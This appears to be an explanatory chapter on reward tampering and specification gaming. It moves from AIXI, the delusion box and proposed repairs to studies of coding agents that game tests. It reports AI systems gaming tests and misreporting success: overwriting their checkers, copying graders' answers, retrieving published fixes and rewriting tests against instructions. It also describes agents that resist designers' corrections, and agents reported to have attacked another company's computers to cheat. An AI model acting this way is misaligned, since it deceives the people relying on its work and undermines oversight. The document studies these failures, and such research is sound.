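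No computer can run AIXI exactly, but an approximation has learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules in advance. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average across all computable worlds when simpler worlds count for more, though another agent may do better in a particular world.

An example with invented numbers shows how AIXI could come to tamper with its reward. A warehouse robot gets 1 point for each box it moves, and two programs fit its experience so far. The box program bases the reward on the boxes moved, while the register program, which is three bits longer, bases it on a number in the computer's memory that normally records them. The robot could skip a box and write 1,000 in the register.

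The register program has an eighth of the box program's weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 1 in 9. Writing in the register is therefore worth about 111 points on average, compared with 1 for moving a box, and AIXI tries it. If the reward is 1,000, that rules out the box program, and AIXI has no further reason to move boxes. Even with one turn left, the attempt would be worthwhile if the register program were up to nine bits longer than the box program. With more turns left, AIXI would try it at even lower probabilities, because it could repeat a success.

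Hutter included a reward so that people, as part of the agent's world, could tell it what is good and wrong. But the decision rule uses only the reward's numerical value, not who sent it or why. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In his 2012 overview, Hutter compared hacking the reward system to taking drugs and guessed that AIXI would probably not do it, because it would die as a result and lose its long-term reward.

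### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had already reached a different conclusion in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They put a *delusion box* between an AIXI-like agent and its world. The box at first passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can send it a new program at any step and then sees whatever that program produces. The box represents any means by which a real agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

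Ring and Orseau considered four agents, which differ in what they maximise and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | Sets its reward to the maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged by its observations | Displays the observations that count as success |
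| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Displays something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it will know about the world by a later date | Avoids using it consistently |

The reward-maximising agent may use the box even if it is unsure that the box exists. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent probability to the box existing, the maximum reward is 1 per step, and honest behaviour in a world with a box earns 0.5. Using the box earns at least 0.7 on average. Behaving honestly earns at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, even if every world without a box would give the agent full reward. In general, the agent will use the box if the probability that it exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average honest reward in a world with a box, and may use it at lower probabilities. For r = 0.9 this threshold is about 91 per cent, so an agent that already earns a lot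 may need more evidence before it tampers.

The goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking success with the box takes one step and real success takes five, the agent uses the box if it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1 in 16.

The prediction-seeking agent learns about its world by making mistakes, each of which rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities by weight. It therefore makes many wrong predictions in a complicated world, but hardly any when it observes an endless row of zeros. Once it is confident that there is a box, it uses the box to replace its observations of the real world with something like the zeros.

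The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out as many possible worlds as it can. The box can show it only what the box's program produces, so the agent learns nothing from it about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI. They argue for most of their claims without formal proofs, and their argument about this agent strictly covers only one that already knows how the true world works. They expect an agent still learning to behave similarly.

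Their recommendation is hard to accept because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to move boxes, or to do anything else people ask, unless it learns something by doing so. It can also get stuck. Aslanides (2016) tested three knowledge-seeking agents in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis with browser demonstrations. Two looked for improbable observations and stopped exploring when they found a source of random noise, much as Burda and colleagues' agents did with the television. The third, which measured how much each observation changed its beliefs, kept exploring. Ring and Orseau's agent also looks for improbable observations, but the worlds in their paper contain no randomness to distract it.

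### Tampering and survival

Ring and Orseau's paper also bears on Hutter's guess that tampering would be fatal. A reward-maximising agent only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of each observation alone, so it can still see danger coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer detect danger.

In Hutter's original model, the agent has a private memory that the world can't reach or damage. Ring and Orseau removed this protection by letting the world read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case they considered, the only alternative to the agent's own code is a "simpleton" that never gets any reward. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it gets full reward for as long as it survives and nothing else affects its total.

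The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it may need to watch for threats before it can safely deceive itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, which in the real world could include people. The risk of death therefore gives these agents a reason to tamper carefully, but it deters them completely only if the tampering itself would kill them.

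### A tile that rewrites every reward

Aslanides built a similar board three years before Majha and colleagues tested their agents. On it, an agent that approximates AIXI looks for a square that dispenses reward. The board also has a blue tile, and stepping on it sets every later reward to about 10¹⁶.

The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile comes within six steps, and then heads straight for the tile. Once it gets there, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides reports no success rate, and he too had built in the opportunity to tamper.

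An agent's beliefs can also keep it from trying to take over its reward. In another of Aslanides's demonstrations, an agent started out believing that the squares next to it were probably traps. It lost 1 point for each step it waited in the corner, but would have lost 5 points a step for ever in a trap. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out. If an ideal reward-maximiser believed as firmly that tampering led to disaster, it would not tamper. Its designers would then be relying on a false belief, which the agent might give up after watching another machine tamper without harm.

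### Judging the future by the present reward function

A more promising repair changes what the agent maximises. Suppose the warehouse robot knows exactly what each action would do:

| What the robot predicts, per step | Moving boxes | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes moved | 1 | 0 |
| Reward reading | 1 | 1,000 |
| Score under its present reward function | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises future readings tampers, because tampering would produce a reading of 1,000 and moving a box would produce a reading of 1. Another robot scores predicted futures with its current reward function, which gives 1 point for each box moved. It moves boxes, because moving a box scores 1 and tampering scores 0. It also predicts that tampering would produce a reading of 1,000, but the reading doesn't affect its score.

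The same reasoning applies if the robot can rewrite the reward function itself. If a new function gave 1,000 points for doing nothing, the robot's future self would stand idle with a perfect score, but the present function gives that future a score of 0. Hibbard's plan to rate futures by people's current values uses the same idea to keep a machine from changing people.

Everitt and colleagues analysed this repair in a 2021 journal article using *causal diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to whatever it maximises. For an ordinary reward-maximiser, one such chain runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's reward. If the agent scores tomorrow with today's function, the direct link from tomorrow's function to the score disappears. The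 analysis holds only if the diagram includes every relevant cause and the agent chooses its actions in the way the diagram assumes.

A repair that keeps the robot from tampering with its reward function can still leave it with an indirect incentive to stop the designers from changing that function, because tomorrow's reward function affects what the robot will do tomorrow. Suppose the designers plan to correct the function so that the robot handles fragile boxes slowly, at one every two steps. The present function scores the corrected future at 0.5 per step and the uncorrected one at 1, so the robot would gain by blocking the correction.

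Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though its reward function will never change, even though it may. This agent gains nothing by blocking a correction, and once the designers have made one, it follows the new function. But it may start work that it abandons or undoes after the correction, and it has no reason to make sure that the correction arrives.

### Utility over a model of the world

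Scoring futures with the present reward function fails if that function takes a camera image as input. The robot could predict that showing the camera a film of a busy warehouse would get a high score from the present function. The function therefore has to score what the robot believes is happening in the warehouse.

An agent with one of Hibbard's *model-based utility functions* (2012) learns a model of its world from its observations and then rates the states of that model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a chess program to show how this differs from maximising reward. If the program maximises reward and is capable enough, it will make its sensors report a win. If it instead assigns a value of 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones, it gains nothing from a false report, because the pieces haven't moved.

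This method requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply when the model is badly wrong, but a model could be good enough for nearly every task and still miss one kind of deception.

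Designers also have to find the part of the model that represents the chessboard. That may be very difficult if the model is a neural network that represents things in its own way, and harder still for something as vague as human happiness. Because the model will also include the agent's own sensors, a utility function can rate a state by what the reward sensor would read in it. Everitt and Hutter describe such a function, and an agent that has it tampers just as a reward-maximiser does.

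### Learning the utility function

Daniel Dewey's *value learners*, from 2011, start with a range of possible utility functions and a probability for each, instead of one finished function. The agent treats its observations as evidence about which function is right, and chooses the action with the highest average value under these functions. The designers have to specify how each observation should change the probabilities. If they get this wrong, the agent can gain by manipulating the evidence.

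Everitt and Hutter give a chess example. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1, as the designers intend, and 1/3 to it being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. An honest loss is therefore worth −1/3 on average, so the agent should prefer the neutral position.

But suppose the agent can lose and also fix its reward sensor at +1. Only the theory that losing is good can explain a reading of +1 after a loss, so the agent will become certain of that theory and value the loss at 1. It therefore chooses to lose and fix the sensor, faking the evidence that losing is good.

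This happens whenever an agent learns values from a reward in this direct way. After the agent reads a reward of 5, the only theories left are those that value the current state at 5, so their average is also 5. The agent is then a reward-maximiser described in different terms. Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that learn goals by watching people, or by asking what to do, could manipulate their evidence too.

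### Value reinforcement learning

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the agent make two predictions about each state that an action might lead to. The *sensor prediction* gives the chance of each reading, taking any tampering into account. The *value prediction* gives the chance of each reading according to the agent's current beliefs about what is valuable. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every state the action could lead to.

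| Action | Sensor prediction: chance of +1 | Value prediction: chance of +1 | Allowed? | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at +1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |

Everitt and Hutter prove that among allowed actions, the agent ranks futures by its current beliefs about value and can't gain by shifting those beliefs. It can still learn from what it observes. For example, seeing milk in the fridge should change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk in it, but deciding to open the fridge shouldn't.

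Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation in which an agent chose among 20 states. Each state combined a situation with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed, fixed at −3 or fixed at +3. A reward-maximiser always chose a sensor fixed at +3. The agent with the new rule could choose only allowed states, which in most configurations of the simulation were only those with an accurate sensor.

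The method assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it, and that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To make them agree, the designers need some situations in which they know nobody has tampered with the sensor. In the simulation, with ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen situations were enough. It is unclear how many a realistic system would need, or whether approximate agreement would be enough.

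Some tampering can still pass the test. If the agent thought it equally likely that losing was good or bad, it could swap the readings +1 and −1, and both would remain equally likely. It would gain nothing by the swap, but if it swapped them by accident, it would learn the opposite of the truth. Including "whatever the sensor reads" in the list of possible utility functions can also cause trouble, because no reading, genuine or faked, can count against that theory. The proof covers only one action and one reward, so it doesn't show that the method is safe for an agent that acts and learns over many steps.

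### Corrupted reward channels

A reward reading can also be wrong without anyone having tampered with it, and the agent may not know which readings to trust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem by giving each state a true reward and an observed one, which may differ. If a state's own reading is the only evidence about it, the agent can't tell whether a high reading comes from an excellent state or a broken sensor. The paper proves that without further assumptions, no agent can be sure of doing well.

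One proposal is to give the agent evidence about a state from elsewhere. For example, a supervisor in a safe office might report that the warehouse is empty while the warehouse's sensor reads 1,000. This works if enough sources are honest and the agent can't control them all.

Their other proposal is to have the agent choose at random among good options instead of taking the best, as quantilizers do. Suppose that, of 100 available states, one is corrupted, so it reads 1 but is worth 0, while 20 read 0.9 correctly and the rest read 0.2. An agent that takes the highest reading gets nothing, but one that chooses at random from the top 21 gets about 0.86 on average. If there were 20 corrupted states instead of one, choosing at random from the top 40 would give only 0.45. Randomising therefore works well only when corrupted states are rare among those with high readings, and an agent that can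 create such states may make them common.

### Remaining objections

None of these repairs corrects a badly written reward function. The robot's current function gives reward for each box moved, so the robot could still carry one box back and forth all day.

Armstrong has raised the possibility that part of a system may tamper even if the system as a whole would not. The proofs treat an agent as one decision-maker with one goal, but real systems often contain several parts that are trained separately. Suppose the robot's planner uses the present reward function but depends on a vision program that is rewarded whenever a second camera confirms its reports. The vision program might learn to report false obstacles that keep the robot away from places where the second camera would not confirm its reports. The planner would then act on false reports, even though its own goal gave it no incentive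 to falsify them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed proposed solutions to wireheading in *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2014) and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. His survey came before value reinforcement learning and the causal diagrams, so its conclusion doesn't directly cover them. Those later results all depend on assuming honest sensors, accurate models or complete diagrams, and nobody has shown how to guarantee these for a machine that can redesign itself. It is also unclear whether ordinary training produces agents that resemble these idealised ones.

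In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with any utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, as long as the function meets a continuity condition. They do this partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. The change doesn't solve the delusion box problem, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also had a goal defined by its observations and still used the box to fake success.

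Their paper does raise a new question about Hutter's guess that the risk of death would deter tampering. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies and gets no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that AIXI could instead treat the missing output as unknown and assume the worst possible reward from then on.

One of their examples shows that this choice can matter. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the world stops before the agent receives the reward. The first step's reward counts for half its value, and each later step counts for half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if stopping means ignorance and the lowest possible reward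 is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. An agent that reasoned this way about a dangerous form of tampering might go ahead, because it would assign the possible end of its world the same reward as an ordinary step.

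## Language models that game their tests

Millions of people use language models, and many of these models have the same fault as the agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners. When a user asks one to fix a program, it may find a way to pass the program's tests without fixing the bug.

### Tests as a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it by reinforcement. For conversation, the reward is typically a rating from a person or from a reward model that has learned people's preferences. For programming, the reward usually comes from automatic tests.

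*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual way to train a *coding agent*, a model with tools for reading files and running commands. The agent gets a description of a fault in a software project and a copy of the project from before the fault was fixed. When the agent finishes, a program runs a set of tests and gives the reward if they pass. No person has to judge the code, so developers can train on a very large number of tasks.

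Each test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose a program must recognise leap years, and the tests try 1999, 2000 and 2024. A program that follows the calendar's rule will pass, but so will one that stores the answers for those three years and treats all other years as ordinary. Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for working code, just as points were a proxy for racing well in CoastRunners.

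Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common, especially on hard tasks. In a common method, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and that out of 16 attempts, one passes by gaming the tests and the 15 honest ones fail. The average is 1/16, so training strongly reinforces the gamed attempt, which scored 15/16 above average. On an easier task where the honest attempts also passed, all 16 would score the same and training would favour none of them.

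### Loopholes learned in training

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers trained it on programming puzzles and, without telling it, left a loophole that let the model's code replace the code that checked it. Before training, the model gamed the check, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It discovered the loophole in every run, after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it gamed the check on about 79 per cent of new problems. In another 14 per cent it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the check. A model trained the same way without the loophole hardly ever did either.

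Under the definitions used earlier, this is reward tampering, because the model replaced the rule that computed its reward. The leap-year program that stores three answers would be specification gaming. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists both kinds among the shortcuts that coding agents take. Some agents weaken the tests or change the settings used to run them, some write code that recognises the test cases, and some look up the fix that a human programmer has already published.

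The Qwen team had seen this last shortcut while training a larger model. They had removed the usual traces of later versions from each copied project, but the agent found other ways to reach the published repair. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) plots the agent's score during training with and without an extra block, which rejected commands that used one route to the answer and told the agent why. Without the block, the agent learned new ways to retrieve the repair as it became more capable. The team read through the agent's work from training with the block and found that gaming had effectively disappeared. The agent also learned to work for longer, from about 50 turns per task to 130.

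We can't tell gaming from skill by the curves alone, because both raise the score. The team bases its claim that the block worked on its own reading and gives no rate. But a second company, Xiaomi, saw the same problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model tended to look up later repairs when the training projects still contained them. Xiaomi removed the repairs before training its own model.

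### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A passed test usually leaves some doubt about whether the agent did the work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of this doubt by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer. In the other, they added a test that required a different answer to the same question.

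The researchers altered 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of faults in real software, and 103 puzzles from a second collection. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks that had one changed answer, but only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles altered in the same way. It passed 54 per cent of the repair tasks that had contradictory tests.

*Steering RL Training* objects that faulty tests may confuse a model about what people want. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples supports this objection. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, had to make a program use the new names for two settings. An altered test favoured an old name, and the model complied with the test, explaining that this kept the program compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was a misunderstanding or an excuse. Confusion is a less likely explanation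 when a model rewrites a test after being explicitly told to leave the tests alone, which is how the Claude models usually passed the contradictory tasks.

### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent leading models were gaming its tests. It also tried adding requests to the prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results.

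| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat." | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack." | 70% |
| A statement that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests that METR ran each prompt only a few times. With 20 runs each, for example, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent would be two runs. The table therefore can't establish that the last two requests reduced gaming or that the first one increased it, but gaming remained common with every prompt.

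*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in artificial data-analysis tasks and tested seven leading agents. The agents gamed the tasks in 57.1 per cent of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid work lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. They often submitted results they had identified as invalid.

Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the wording of a prompt could greatly affect how often models cheated. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The strictest prompt forbade cheating and also told the model to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, which gave it an acceptable way to finish without passing.

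Stricter wording had less effect on the larger repair tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent. When the researchers also let the model end the task by flagging it for a person, the rate fell to 9 per cent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option to stop seems to help more than a prohibition alone, at least for OpenAI's models, but it suits impossible tasks better than hard but possible ones.

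### Gaming when honest work would succeed

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one task, which required searching a large log file, o3 found the grader's list of answers nearby and copied it, which took two steps instead of about eight.

Each task also had a harder version with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. This table gives results for five of the models.

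| Model | Success, standard tasks | Gaming, standard tasks | Gaming, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models gamed more on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Some of the increases, including Claude Opus 4.5's, are too small to mean much individually. Thaman concludes that models turn to shortcuts when honest work takes much more effort than gaming.

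In ImpossibleBench, however, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This is compatible with Thaman's result, because Thaman made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. In ImpossibleBench, honest work on an impossible task fails no matter how easy the original was, and even cheating takes more effort in a complicated program.

Gui tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The projects contained no trace of the later repairs, and the agents had no internet access. Nearly every model still went looking for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui calls this a shortcut learned from training tasks that leaked their answers. That fits what Alibaba and Xiaomi saw, though Gui studied finished models, not their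 training. Gui's count of such cases may include some honest work. The most serious category includes listing the software packages installed on the computer, and an agent could have had an honest reason to do that in one task, which was to make a package meet a version requirement in Arch Linux, an operating system.

### Do stronger models game more?

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They had agents build 30 complete programs, the smallest about 1,500 lines long and the largest, the core of an operating system, about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that used the features together. The measure of gaming was

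gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. The gap also grew with program length. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

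The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent built a table of stored outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97 per cent of these tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

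Such cases were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but not as deliberate gaming. Their gap therefore includes poor engineering, so there is good reason to expect it to shrink as models improve. ImpossibleBench, by contrast, measures only whether a model will break its instructions to pass, and a stronger model has more ways to do that.

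Thaman's results suggest that training matters more than ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the two highest success rates on the standard tasks, yet Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed them, while o3 did so 11.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, gamed the tasks 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement. This is strong evidence that the later training made the difference, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

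A low rate of gaming in one model is also weak evidence about how its successors will behave on other tests. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early set of tasks in about 80 per cent of its attempts in 2026. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another set of repair tasks. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers, apparently to cheat on a test.

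### The goblins in ChatGPT

Language models that game their tests resemble the boat that looped for points in the lagoon. A fault in ChatGPT's style was closer to the narrow taste of Yudkowsky's civilisation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how several of the company's models came to fill their answers with references to goblins.

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A researcher who had noticed the model mentioning goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI wasn't very worried at the time, and it doesn't say how common the words were to begin with.

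The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, a reward encouraged the style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 per cent of its datasets, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

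The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI also used its models' answers to train later models, which learned from them to mention the creatures that the reward had made more common. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

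Even a mild preference can grow quickly in this kind of loop. Suppose 1 answer in 100 mentions a goblin (odds of 1 to 99), and each round of training doubles those odds. After seven rounds, the odds are 128 to 99, so more than half of the answers mention one.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding product which, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), forbade any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant.

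The designers wanted playfulness, and the reward favoured one sign of it, much as a smile is one sign of happiness. But the goblins were only a decoration in answers that were otherwise varied and often useful. The loop also ran through OpenAI's own training process, so people could see it and interrupt it. A model can pick up a habit like this without having goblins as a goal, and the case is no evidence that it would take extra steps to get more of them.

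### Making tests harder to game

Thaman reduced gaming by protecting the grading files, checking each step and limiting which files the agent could read. Across all models and tasks, the gaming rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Unless designers keep improving these measures, Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

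Other changes to the tests had drawbacks or mixed results. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them avoided this loss, though it stopped only some kinds of cheating. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements.

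Developers can also punish gaming during training. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty for every gamed answer kept the rate of gaming near zero, and the model ended up better at programming than one trained without the loophole. When the researchers left gamed answers out of training instead of penalising them, the rate was 0.9 per cent. Both methods used a perfect detector, which the researchers had because they had built the loophole themselves. A penalty based on an imperfect detector, which read the model's internal activity and was right about 80 per cent of the time, also brought the rate to zero. But with a detector that the researchers had deliberately made wrong 10 per cent of the time, the rate averaged 15 per cent. The detector that read internal activity had been trained on examples of the loophole, which developers would not have if they didn't know where their loopholes were.

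### Permission during training

A stranger remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that it may game the tests. This affects the link between the instruction and the behaviour that training reinforces.

| Instruction in training | What the model does | What the reward reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | Games the tests | Gaming when someone asks for a repair |
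| Pass the tests by any means | Games the tests | Gaming when someone permits it |

The reward and the code are the same in both rows. After training, developers remove the permission and users ask the model for repairs. A model trained as in the first row has learned to respond to such requests by gaming. A model trained as in the second row has learned to game only when given the permission, which it no longer receives. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the conditions of normal use. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of one such permission, in which researchers ask the model to game whenever it can because this will help them understand their training tasks.

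*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the idea on the small model Qwen 2 7B, using training examples that all gamed their tests. With two of the four permissions tried, the model did better after this training than before. Instructions unrelated to gaming worked much less well, so the meaning of the permission seems to matter. It may not be the whole explanation, since *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt.

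Results from reinforcement learning are less consistent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models gamed nearly every task while they had permission and almost none once the researchers removed it. *Steering RL Training* reports only modest protection, which varied widely from run to run, and some loss of programming ability. The experiments used different tasks and permissions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

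Permission also leaves the tests as easy to game as before. It is meant to limit what the model learns from gaming them, including any spread to other misconduct. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe its use in training Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that this model tried to game about 80 per cent of its attempts at one set of tasks. Permission evidently didn't prevent gaming there, but we can't tell from that figure whether it helped unless we can compare the model with a version trained without permission.

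## Whether training on reward produces a system that wants reward

When a coding agent rewrites its tests, it is usually doing something that training has rewarded, but we can't infer from this that it wants reward. In CoastRunners, reward made circling more common, but the agent controlling the boat may not have wanted points.

Three explanations fit most cases of gaming. The agent may have a habit of changing the tests in situations like this one. It may aim to pass tests, and look for anything that makes them pass. Or it may aim to get reward, and care about the tests only because they determine its score. These explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary training but different behaviour elsewhere.

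| Situation | Habit | Goal of passing tests | Goal of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar trick passes the tests | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |
| Only a new kind of trick would pass them | Doesn't look for it | Looks for it | Looks for it |
| The agent learns that the tests no longer affect its reward | Still uses the old trick | Still tries to pass | Loses interest in the tests |
| The agent can set its reward without passing the tests | Ignores the chance | Ignores the chance | Sets its reward |

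Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern within a system that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to high reward. Such a motivation need not resemble a human desire or involve a long-term plan.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning usually don't try to maximise reward. He had believed that they did when he finished his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing a task to finishing the task unrewarded, and he doesn't expect reward to be the main goal of trained agents.

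Turner's argument starts from the fact that when a reward arrives, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. Before the first bite, she thought that the shop was nearby, that her friends would be fun, and that she should lift the slice to her mouth. The reward strengthened those thoughts but didn't add a new thought about reward. If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead and moved her a little closer to wireheading.

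The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its network. Turner doubts that it would then want to press the button itself. Its training has strengthened the habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up, while pressing the button would strengthen only the habit of pressing the button. If the robot cares about rubbish and can foresee this change, it has a reason to leave the button alone. The warehouse robot that judged futures by its present reward function refused to tamper for a similar reason. Theorists designed that robot to reason this way, but Turner expects ordinary training to produce agents that do so.

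Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't imply that they will pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching an exit, and the exit is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, exits and red things equally. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal.

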